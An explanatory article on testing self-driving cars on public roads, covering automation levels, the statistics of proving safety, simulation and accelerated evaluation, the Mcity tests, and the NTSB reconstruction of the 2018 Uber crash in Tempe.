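# Testing self-driving cars on public roads: the risk to bystanders and what the trials show

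## What road testing is and whom it puts at risk

A self-driving car uses sensors to detect the road and whatever is on it, and software to decide how to steer, accelerate and brake. Road testing means running such a car in ordinary traffic on public streets while its software is still being developed. Bystanders, meaning anyone outside the car whom its failures could hurt, did not agree to take part in the test. They include pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles.

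Cars with test permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads in the year to November 2025, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026). Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, offers the public driverless rides in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It has roughly 4,000 cars and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In September 2026 it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, according to the state's regulator (cited in Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

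### Driver assistance and automated driving

Engineers and regulators share a vocabulary that comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). This standard, from an engineers' association, sorts cars into six levels by how the work is divided between human and machine. Many ordinary cars already hold their lane and keep their distance for long stretches, and their owners often call them self-driving, though engineers and regulators do not.

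| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing continuous; it may warn, or brake for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and corrects the system |
| 3 | Drives, under set conditions | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives, under set conditions, and brings the car to a stable stop if it cannot go on | Nothing; the car may be empty |
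| 5 | As Level 4, wherever a human could reasonably drive | Nothing |

The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the car has driver assistance, and a human must watch it all the time. From Level 3 up, it has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving within stated limits. *EU's first Level 4 self-driving highway test* (Popa, 2026) reports that a Belgian company, Aidoptation, has a permit to test a Level 4 car on motorways at 120 km/h. Tesla's FSD, by contrast, is a Level 2 product and leaves the human legally in charge, the article notes.

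To a bystander, a Level 4 test car with an employee at the wheel looks much like a Level 2 car with its owner at the wheel. SAE International assigns the level by what the developer intends the finished product to do, so a prototype stays at Level 4 even while a person supervises it. The level therefore does not show how well the car drives today.

### How an ADS drives

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The crash led the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, to publish a detailed account of the car's automated driving system in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

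The car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, a roof-mounted device that measures distance with pulses of laser light. Software combined their signals and classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then used the class to predict where the object would go. If it had classified an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it generally assigned the object the goal of travelling along that lane, and it projected several possible paths from that goal and the object's earlier positions. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as standing still. If a projected path crossed the car's own, the system changed its plan and then its speed or heading.

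Other designs divide the work a little differently, but their later steps also depend on earlier ones. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, 2020), a survey of testing methods, describes a perception unit that feeds every other part of the software, so a mistake there can spoil a plan that would have been sound on correct information. The survey also explains why engineers have to run the system to find such mistakes. Perception relies on neural networks, whose internal connections come from training rather than from a programmer, and nobody can tell from those connections what the network will do with an unfamiliar scene.

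Developers test each ADS within its operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather, hours and area for which they designed it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Waymo's own staff, describes these limits for the company's driverless cars near Phoenix, Arizona. The cars worked in part of the city's eastern suburbs, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, at any time of day or night, but not in heavy rain or dust storms. Software can enforce some of these limits, but people have to enforce others. Uber's system would not switch on away from routes that the company had mapped, as the NTSB describes, but the person in the car had to notice when the weather became unsuitable.

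### From the simulator to paying passengers

Development usually moves from simulation to a closed track and then to public roads, where a failure can kill someone. In simulation, the software drives a virtual car through virtual traffic, so crashes harm no one. On a closed track, a real car faces hazards that engineers have staged. In practice the three kinds of testing overlap, because companies with cars on the road continue to use simulators and tracks.

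Supervised testing is the first stage that involves the public. A safety driver sits at the wheel, watches the road and the ADS, and must take over when the system fails. Companies and regulators also call this person an operator, test driver, supervisor or specialist. In some trials the employee sits elsewhere in the car and can only stop it. Schwall and colleagues explain that Waymo's operators watch while the system is working and do not navigate, plan or steer. Uber told its operators to hold their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal.

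A disengagement is the moment when control passes from the ADS to the human. Either can initiate it. In Uber's cars, the operator could brake, steer, accelerate or push down a red knob, and the system could hand over control on its own, with a sound, when it reached the end of its mapped area or a sensor failed. Only a tiny fraction of disengagements are related to safety, according to Schwall and colleagues, so a bare count is a poor measure of risk. Definitions of disengagement also differ in what they include. California's 2026 rules move to reports of safety-relevant system failures. Stakeholders had wanted these to replace disengagement reports to avoid overreporting of routine events, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

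In driverless operation, nobody on board is responsible for taking over, though people may still help remotely. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises the object as an empty bag and tells the car to go on. The assistant only advises, while the automated driving system does all the driving. Besides saving the cost of a safety driver, developers have a technical reason to reach this stage. When a safety driver steps in, no one directly observes what the car would have done alone.

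Paid service is the last stage. California requires companies to follow this order and, for light vehicles, to complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase before they can apply to deploy, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Vehicles with safety drivers covered 3,945,171 of the state's 4,498,066 test miles in the year to November 2024, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

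The line between a trial and an open service is partly a legal convenience. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, rules the state adopted in April 2026, defines a test vehicle as one that a company operates for testing, and allows members of the public to ride in it as long as nobody pays. The distinction depends on purpose and payment, neither of which changes how the car behaves at a junction. In early 2020, Waymo's ride services around Phoenix gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which 5 to 10 percent were driverless and the rest had an operator at the wheel.

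The software also keeps changing. Schwall and colleagues caution that their results mainly describe Waymo's system as it drove in 2019, not the version in use when they published. The same limit applies to almost any safety record of a self-driving fleet, because the company has usually replaced the software by the time the miles have been driven. Companies release each new version with some evidence from simulation and earlier versions, but after little or no driving on the road. A commercial car running a recent update may therefore be as much of an experiment for a nearby cyclist as a car labeled as a test vehicle.

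### Why developers need real roads

Concas and colleagues think that developers should do as little road testing as possible. They argue that a car would need millions of hours of driving to meet every situation that can arise on a public road, and that any unforeseen fault during that time endangers the drivers around it. They would rather stage the dangerous situations in a simulator, where a bad decision hurts no one.

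Odd situations are rare, and their rarity is the best argument for testing on public roads. If something happens once in many thousands of hours, the engineers who write the simulator's scenarios may never have seen it or thought of it. A simulator can vary and combine the scenes it has been given, but it cannot be relied on to contain behaviour that nobody has described. Much of the odd behaviour comes from other road users. Nearly all the contacts in Waymo's Phoenix data involved a broken traffic rule or some other error by a human road user, and the definition of a contact had to be wide enough to include a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

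Engineers call the situations that nobody has foreseen, and that the car would handle badly, "unknown unsafe" scenarios. California's rules mention them among the things that a developer may address in its safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. It is a peculiar thing to ask for evidence about. No one can list the members of the category, so the developer can only show that it has looked hard, and public roads are one of the places to look. (How many miles it would take to prove a low crash rate is a separate and much larger matter.)

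Developers then recreate events from road tests in simulation. When a Waymo operator takes over, engineers can start a simulation from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor readings and let the software drive on for a few seconds to see what it would have done. If other road users would have reacted differently, the simulation uses a model of human reactions to predict their behavior. The company then adds the episode to a library of scenarios on which it can test later versions of the software. Supervised testing can expose a defect, prevent a crash and leave a record that engineers can use to fix the software, but only if the safety driver acts in time.

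### What stands between a defect and a bystander

According to the NTSB, errors and failures are normal in a developmental automated driving system, as in any product under development, but this kind of product is developed partly on public roads. A developer can repair the defects it knows about, or keep the car away from places where they matter. Trials are meant to find the defects it doesn't know about. Many of these will first appear on a quiet street, where the safety driver corrects the car and reports the event, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will first appear when a person is in front of the car, as some will.

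A self-driving system can miss a real hazard, or it can brake for one that does not exist and endanger whoever is following. Making the software quicker to brake tends to reduce missed hazards but increase unnecessary braking, so a developer cannot eliminate the risk just by making the system more cautious.

A supervised trial therefore relies on more than the ADS for safety. If the system fails, the safety driver should notice and take over. If the driver also fails, another safeguard may still act, such as automatic emergency braking (AEB), a standard feature on many cars that brakes when a collision is imminent. The NTSB calls these layers of redundancy, an idea familiar from aviation. Any layer can fail, but harm requires all of them to fail at once.

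The layers add less protection if they do not fail independently, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. A safety driver who has watched the ADS perform well for weeks may start to watch it less closely. AEB may also fail to prevent a collision at higher speeds. In European tests that the NTSB cites, a Volvo with the same generation of AEB as Uber's car avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph, while Uber tested at up to 45 mph. Braking that only slows the car would still reduce the force of an impact. But a developer may switch the factory system off, as Uber had done during ADS operation because of possible radar interference. On a vehicle built only for driverless use, emergency braking is part of the ADS, according to SAE International, so it cannot be counted as a separate layer.

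If everything fails, some people are more exposed to harm than others. The safety driver is paid and trained, and has a seat belt and a brake pedal. People in other vehicles have seat belts and a steel body around them, though they never agreed to the trial. Pedestrians and cyclists have no such protection. In the national figures that Schwall and colleagues use for comparison, collisions in which a human-driven car strikes a pedestrian or cyclist make up about 2 percent of American crashes and 33 percent of fatal ones. In Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix and Tempe, they make up 41 percent of fatal crashes.

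## How many miles would prove a car safe, and how far simulation can replace them

The most direct way to measure a self-driving car's safety is to drive it in ordinary traffic and count the deaths. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles that would take. Its benchmark for human drivers is the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 road deaths that year. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 7,000 years to cover the average distance per death.

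### The distance without a death

Let F be the car's true death rate per mile. If every mile carries the same risk, and nothing that happens in one mile affects the next, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n. A car with a high death rate would seldom get through a long run without one, so a long clean run is evidence against a high rate. To claim with confidence C that the rate is no higher than F, a tester needs a run so long that a car at exactly F would have completed it with a probability of only 1 − C:

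(1 − F)^n = 1 − C

When F is tiny, (1 − F)^n is almost exactly e^(−Fn), and the equation becomes

n = −ln(1 − C) / F

Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. This distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by that rate. In Kalra and Paddock's example, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover it.

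Here, 95 percent confidence means that a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would fail the test 95 times in 100, not that the car is 95 percent likely to be safe. Safer cars would often fail too. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and even a car with a tenth of the human rate would fail about one time in four. Kalra and Paddock therefore treat 275 million miles as a lower bound.

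### Measuring a rate and beating the human one

Any fleet that drives far enough will be involved in deaths, so a tester may prefer to estimate the death rate. With x deaths, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so estimating the rate to within 20 percent takes 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles.

Showing that the car is better than human drivers takes even longer if the advantage is modest. If the car's true death rate is 20 percent below the human one, the tester would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of a statistically significant result. An 80 percent chance would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the imagined fleet. If the car's death rate is only 5 percent lower, the distance is 215 billion miles.

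| What the tester wants to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human one (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

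Later writers have sometimes misquoted these numbers. Zhao and Peng (2017), in *From the Lab to the Street*, a white paper from the University of Michigan's Mcity test centre, give 11 billion miles as the distance needed to show with 80 percent confidence that a car is 90 percent safer than human drivers. The original figure is for a car that is 20 percent safer, with 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power. The error matters because larger improvements take far fewer miles to show. If a car really were 90 percent safer, it would probably take less than half a billion miles to show that it is safer than human drivers.

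In 2016 no self-driving fleet had as many as 100 cars. Waymo now has about 4,000, which would cover 275 million miles in under four months at the speed and hours Kalra and Paddock assumed, and the company has already driven hundreds of millions of driverless miles. Their estimate of how many years the testing would take is therefore out of date, but their estimate of the miles needed still holds. Their main conclusion was that nobody could gather this evidence before releasing the cars to the public, and Waymo has gathered its miles largely by running a public service.

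### Injuries and crashes

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and reported crashes about 174 times as common, so comparing a car with human drivers on these measures takes proportionally fewer miles. Showing that a car matches the human injury rate would take 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, less than half the distance test cars drove in California in a year.

Judging the risk of death from crash counts requires assuming that the car's crashes are fatal about as often as human drivers' crashes. There is no strong reason to expect this. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol plays a part in 41 percent of fatal crashes, a factor that doesn't affect software. But software can also fail in ways that people rarely do, for instance by not braking at all for a pedestrian it has misclassified. A car like that might have very few minor crashes, and so look very safe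 by its crash count until it killed someone.

The benchmark is also less certain for minor events, because people often don't report them. With estimates for unreported cases added, the human figures rise from 77 to 103 injuries and from 190 to 382 crashes per 100 million miles. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, shows how much this matters. It had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, of which four were serious enough to require a report to the authorities. Four crashes in that distance is about 310 per 100 million miles. That is worse than the human drivers' reported rate and better than their estimated true rate. (Four crashes are too few to settle the matter in any case.)

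The death rate from human driving in the United States fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. A self-driving car that matches one year's rate may therefore not match a later year's.

### What the test costs the people nearby

A car exactly at the human benchmark would on average be involved in 3 deaths over the 275 million miles. At 95 percent confidence, the required distance n is about 3/F, so a car with failure rate F can expect about 3 failures over that distance, whatever F is. The longer tests would involve more deaths. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent requires observing 96 deaths, and the 11-billion-mile comparison would involve about 99, even though the car being tested is safer than a human driver.

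Some of these people would be inside the car rather than bystanders, because the benchmark counts both. Human drivers would have been involved in about as many deaths over the same distance. That comparison is fair for a taxi that replaces someone's drive, but less fair for a test car that circles a neighbourhood to collect data, because nobody would have driven those miles without the test.

Counting deaths would give a tester little early warning of a dangerous car. A car with ten times the human death rate would run about 9 million miles, on average, before its first death, which is about as far as all the test cars in California together drive in a year. It would have a 90 percent chance of completing its first million miles without killing anyone, and the tester would need 27.5 million miles without a death to rule out a rate that high with 95 percent confidence. A death within 9 million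 miles would not prove the car unsafe either, because a car as safe as a human driver has almost a one in ten chance of a death over that distance. Stopping good cars by mistake also does harm, because human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* discusses this problem.

These calculations assume that the car drives alone. A safety driver should reduce the harm from crashes, but the safety record then reflects the car and the driver together.

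Testers can also reduce the danger by choosing where and when to drive. Arief, Glynn and Zhao (2018), in *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles*, sorted a city's roads into 16 groups of routes and the day into eight periods. Their method starts with combinations whose estimated risk is low, even after allowing for uncertainty, and picks the one expected to give the tester the most information. As the estimates improve, the method adds riskier roads and hours. It reached the required accuracy in 100 test drives, compared with 564 when drives were chosen at random, and at lower average risk. But this was a numerical experiment that used records of human-driven cars in place of data from a self-driving one. The authors also warn that results from selected roads may not hold for the rest.

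### Counting evidence from before the trial

Kalra and Paddock's formula leaves out what the developer knew before the trial, which Bayesian statistics can include. The assessor starts with a probability for each possible death rate and updates these probabilities as the cars drive more miles. The starting probabilities are called the prior. If the trial produces no deaths, the result depends heavily on the prior, and few people could justify the probability they chose for every possible rate.

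*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a few statements from the assessor. In the main example, the assessor states a confidence θ that the car meets its engineering goal of a death rate ε, 100 times lower than the human rate p. The assessor also sets a lower limit on any car's death rate, because tyres and engines can fail too. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

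For a trial without deaths, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the human rate. The odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver after n clean miles are then

[θ / (1 − θ)] × e^((p − ε)n)

A 95 percent probability means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90 percent confidence has odds of 9 to 1 and needs the miles to multiply them by about 2.1, which takes 69 million. An assessor who starts at 10 percent has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million. Strong prior evidence thus cuts the 275 million miles by three quarters, and weak evidence adds to them. (The comparison is a loose one, since this 95 percent is a probability that the car is safe enough, which Kalra and Paddock's is not.)

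The saving depends on being 90 percent sure, before any road test, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come partly from simulation and partly from a separate safety system that can stop the car. If that system were simple and did not rely on machine learning, engineers could verify it by conventional methods. They admit that more research is needed on how to justify such strong confidence. It seems hard to justify, because even a simple safety system has to detect a pedestrian before it can stop the car.

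Conservative inference still assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that miles are independent. Deaths also sharply increase the mileage it requires. In one example, the fleet has had 43 deaths, the number expected in Kalra and Paddock's 5-billion-mile comparison. Supporting the same claim then requires about 79 billion miles, even for an assessor who began with 90 percent confidence.

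### What an update does to the old miles

Every calculation so far treats F as a fixed property of one car in one setting. A software update changes F, usually for the better, but an update that fixes ten faults can introduce a new one. Zhao and colleagues point out that a long trend of improvement doesn't rule this out. The trend describes past updates on average, but the risk to bystanders depends on the latest one. If that update made the car ten times as deadly, a forecast based on the trend would not change until failures began to occur.

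Zhao and colleagues extended their method to two versions so that the old miles aren't all wasted after each update. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the new version needs no further driving. At 99 percent certainty, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version needed.

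The paper calls that last figure an apparent paradox. It arises because we start with a strong belief in the old version's design, but only a weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse. If we are 80 percent certain that it is no worse, extra miles driven by the old version weaken the case for the new one beyond some point, because they make it more likely that the old version was superb and the new one is not.

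A change of place or season raises the same difficulty. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer with the same software. Fewer of the situations it meets in summer are hazardous. In the paper's worked example, 1,000 winter situations handled without failure replace only about 120 summer ones as evidence of safety, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

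### Replaying recorded drives

Because road miles are slow and dangerous to collect, developers also look for evidence in other sources, such as recordings of earlier drives. Engineers can feed the stored sensor data to a new version of the software and check whether it detects a cyclist sooner than the old version did. The test uses real scenes, including their oddities, and puts nobody at risk.

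A recording no longer applies once the new software would have acted differently. From that point, engineers need a model of how other people would react, as Waymo's engineers do after a takeover. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses this problem for a safety monitor that can override the car's plans. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Checking this requires reconstructing what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on the model used.

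Salako and Muhammad also show that the amount of detail in the log matters. In one of their examples, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two by missing a hazard and two by braking unnecessarily. A coarser log might record only the total of four errors. They find that even if an assessor makes cautious assumptions to compensate for the missing detail, the resulting claims can still be dangerously optimistic.

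### Making rare events common

A full simulator creates the other road users as well, so it can supply as many miles as the computers can run. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. That is more than the 8.8 billion that Kalra and Paddock called for to estimate a death rate. Waymo's simulated miles would have been enough for that estimate if each were as informative as a real mile and the software had stayed the same.

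Most simulated miles, like most real ones, are uneventful. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes how the amount of data needed often grows dramatically as the events of interest become rarer. Importance sampling reduces the amount of data needed. Engineers make dangerous behaviour much more frequent in the simulator than in real traffic, then correct for the exaggeration when they count the crashes.

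Call a simulated drive x. Let P(x) be its probability in normal traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic. The crash rate per drive is then approximately

(1/n) × Σ W(x) × A(x), with W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

where the sum runs over n simulated drives and A(x) is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The weight W(x) shrinks each crash by as much as the engineers had inflated its probability.

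Suppose that in normal traffic another driver swerves into the car's lane once in 500,000 trips, and the car fails to avoid half of these swerves. It then crashes once in a million trips. In simulation, engineers make swerves 10,000 times more frequent, or once in 50 trips, and run 10,000 trips. They see about 200 swerves and 100 crashes. To correct for the extra swerves, they count each crash as 1/10,000 of a crash, for a total of 0.01. Dividing by 10,000 trips gives the true rate of one in a million. With 100 crashes, the margin of error is about 20 percent. Ordinary simulation would need around 100 million trips to match that.

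In car testing, this approach is usually called *accelerated evaluation*. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied it to human drivers changing lanes in front of an automated car, and used an automatic search to find the most efficient way to exaggerate the danger. Zhao and Peng claimed in their white paper that such methods reduce the necessary testing by a factor of 300 to 100,000, so that 1,000 test miles could replace up to 100 million. At that time the method covered only two situations: following another car and having one cut in.

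### The Mcity tests

The fullest published attempt to turn these ideas into a test comes from the same university. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) designed a two-part test for outside evaluators who cannot inspect the software. They tried it on Autoware.Universe, a free Level 4 system that researchers use widely. They acknowledge that Autoware may well drive worse than commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the results are more informative about the test than about the industry.

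The first part, the Driver Licensing Test, resembles a human driving test. It has 14 set situations, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing the road. For the cut-in, the team took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and sorted the possible starting distances and speeds by how hard the tested car would have to brake. They left out the trivial and impossible cases and sampled the hard ones most densely. They ran each case three times, and the car failed the situation if it had a single collision.

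Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It avoided a pedestrian on a crosswalk in all 50 cases, but hit a pedestrian crossing elsewhere in 26 of 33. In one of those collisions, the pedestrian was almost 15 metres ahead at the start, which the team rated as low risk. The software didn't brake until the car was very close, and then braked weakly. When an oncoming car drifted into its lane, Autoware crashed in all 51 cases.

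The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, uses importance sampling. The car drives laps of a simulated copy of Mcity's streets, with traffic lights, three roundabouts and other vehicles that mostly behave as in normal traffic. At each moment the simulator identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres up to 3,000 times more probable. After about 3,500 drives, the team corrected for the added danger and estimated Autoware's crash rate at 3.01 per 1,000 miles. Human drivers in Michigan have 3 crashes per million miles, about a thousandth of that rate.

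The team found, without putting anyone near the car, that it would have crashed about every 330 miles on a public road. They also found faults they had not been looking for. In one small roundabout, the car sometimes stopped and stayed stuck, but only when another vehicle entered at a particular angle and distance. The developers fixed this after the team reported it. At a junction, the car gave way to a vehicle facing a red light because the software that predicts other vehicles' movements did not account for traffic signals.

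In these simulations, the team bypassed perception and gave the software the true position of every object. The estimated crash rate therefore reflects planning errors but not perception errors. Autoware could have crashed more often if it had relied on its own cameras and lidar.

A revised version of the work shows how much a pass depends on the choice of cases. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) renamed the first part of the test the Behavioral Competency Test and changed how they select cases. Autoware again passed 6 of 14 situations, but a different six. It now passed the cut-in and a car drifting over from the next lane, but failed the left turn across traffic and the merge into a roundabout, both of which it had passed before. It crashed in under 3 percent of the left-turn runs, so a slightly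 different sample of cases could easily have missed those crashes.

In the companion paper on method, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that a car that handles one case will very probably handle similar cases, and they use this to calculate how many cases are enough. In their example of a vehicle cutting in, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The roundabout fault gives reason to doubt this, because it appeared only in a narrow range of positions, with normal driving on either side. A test could pass the neighbouring cases without finding it.

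### Real cars on a closed track

A track test uses real parts that a simulator simplifies, such as tyres, brakes and sensors. The Mcity team tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software in two situations, one with a car turning left across its path and one with a child stepping into the road away from a crosswalk. The other car and the child were dummies on low robotic platforms that a vehicle can drive over. The Tesla, travelling at about 20 mph, stopped in time in all ten runs.

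Ten runs can prove little, as the zero-failure formula shows. Even if the ten had been a random sample of such encounters, a car that failed one in four of them would have more than a 5 percent chance of passing all ten. The team ran so few because time and equipment were limited, and they present the exercise as a demonstration.

The team also put Autoware in a real car, alone on a track, and surrounded it with virtual traffic. In one test, a virtual car ran a red light and the real car braked too late to avoid it. This kind of test uses a real car's braking but virtual traffic, so it can include many dangerous encounters without putting other road users at risk. But here the team again gave the software the positions of the other vehicles directly.

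### What a simulator leaves out

The Mcity simulation did reveal faults in the car's software that nobody had predicted, through unusual combinations of ordinary events, such as one vehicle entering a roundabout as another passes. But if the simulator's makers left out a kind of event, it has zero probability in the simulated traffic. It never occurs, so the weights used in importance sampling cannot correct for its absence.

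In 2017, Zhao and Peng listed situations their method did not yet cover, including snow, fog, hand signals, drivers who run red lights and pedestrians who cross where they shouldn't. Engineers have since been able to add several of these to simulators because the situations had already been identified. They can also simulate the Tempe crash now that it has happened.

The other weakness is the model of human behaviour. In the Mcity simulator, each simulated driver has some chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, and these lapses lead to crashes. The team adjusted the chances of different errors until the simulated crashes resembled those in Michigan's records. The simulated traffic then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00. But the team compared the model with the same five years of data they had used to tune it, so the match is weak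 evidence that the model would predict anything new. The records also mostly describe people driving among other people, so they contain little about how a driver reacts when the car in front has no one in it and stops for no visible reason.

An error in this model carries over into the estimated crash rate. If real drivers swerve five times as often as simulated ones, the estimate in the earlier example will be a fifth of the true rate. Running more simulations makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error. Liu and colleagues name the difficulty of simulating realistic human behaviour and sensor data as the main obstacles to trusting simulated results.

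Simulation is therefore much better at rejecting a car than at approving one. A car that crashes every 330 simulated miles is too dangerous for public roads, even if the simulator is wrong by a factor of ten. A simulated rate of one death per 100 million miles is harder to use, because checking it requires comparing the simulator with equally rare real events, and collecting those takes the hundreds of millions of road miles that the simulator was meant to avoid.

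## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, shortly before 10 p.m. on Sunday, March 18, 2018. Her death was the first to involve an autonomous test vehicle, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2023). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system (ADS). The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car.

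Cameras recorded the road and the cabin, and the ADS logged what it detected and planned, so the NTSB could reconstruct nearly every tenth of a second of the crash. The times here come from its final report of November 2019 and differ slightly from those in its preliminary report.

### The last six seconds

The SUV was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The northbound side has two through lanes and, near the crash site, two left-turn lanes. Herzberg set out from the median, on the SUV's left. She had to cross the turn lanes and the left through lane to reach the right-hand lane, where the SUV was travelling at just under the 45 mph limit.

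| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class the ADS gave her | Predicted path and planned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path yet; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Standing still and moving along the left lane by turns |
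| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane; the ADS plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path; the ADS recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the SUV's path; an alarm sounds and the ADS plans to slow gently |
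| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The SUV had already slowed by a few miles per hour before the impact, mostly for a right turn at the next junction.

### Why the ADS did not predict her path

The sensors detected Herzberg for 5.6 seconds while she walked across the road, but the ADS failed to turn those detections into a correct prediction of her path.

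The ADS discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's class. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, the ADS could not work out the pedestrian's direction immediately after each change, so it treated her as standing still. If the new class lasted a little longer, the ADS could calculate her movement again, but it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane was travelling along that lane. It alternated between these two wrong predictions until 1.5 seconds before impact, and neither put her in the SUV's path.

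The investigators' reports give no reason for the rule. One possible reason is that a change of class can mean the software has confused two objects, so the old positions may belong to the wrong one. But the rule also made the ADS lose the direction of travel of any object it could not classify consistently. This was a poor design choice, because a driver can notice that something is crossing the road without knowing what it is.

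The automated driving system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and doing so might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross the road. It assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. Elsewhere, it could predict that a pedestrian would cross only from their measured movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

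Uber knew that people cross streets away from crosswalks, but its software could not reliably handle this. Its safety drivers had practised for it on a closed course with motorised dummies, and they told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber had set the ADS to treat a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) of more than 5 metres per second cubed. On that stretch of road, the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g.

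In an emergency, the automated driving system first delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression." During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take over. The system did not alert the driver when the delay began.

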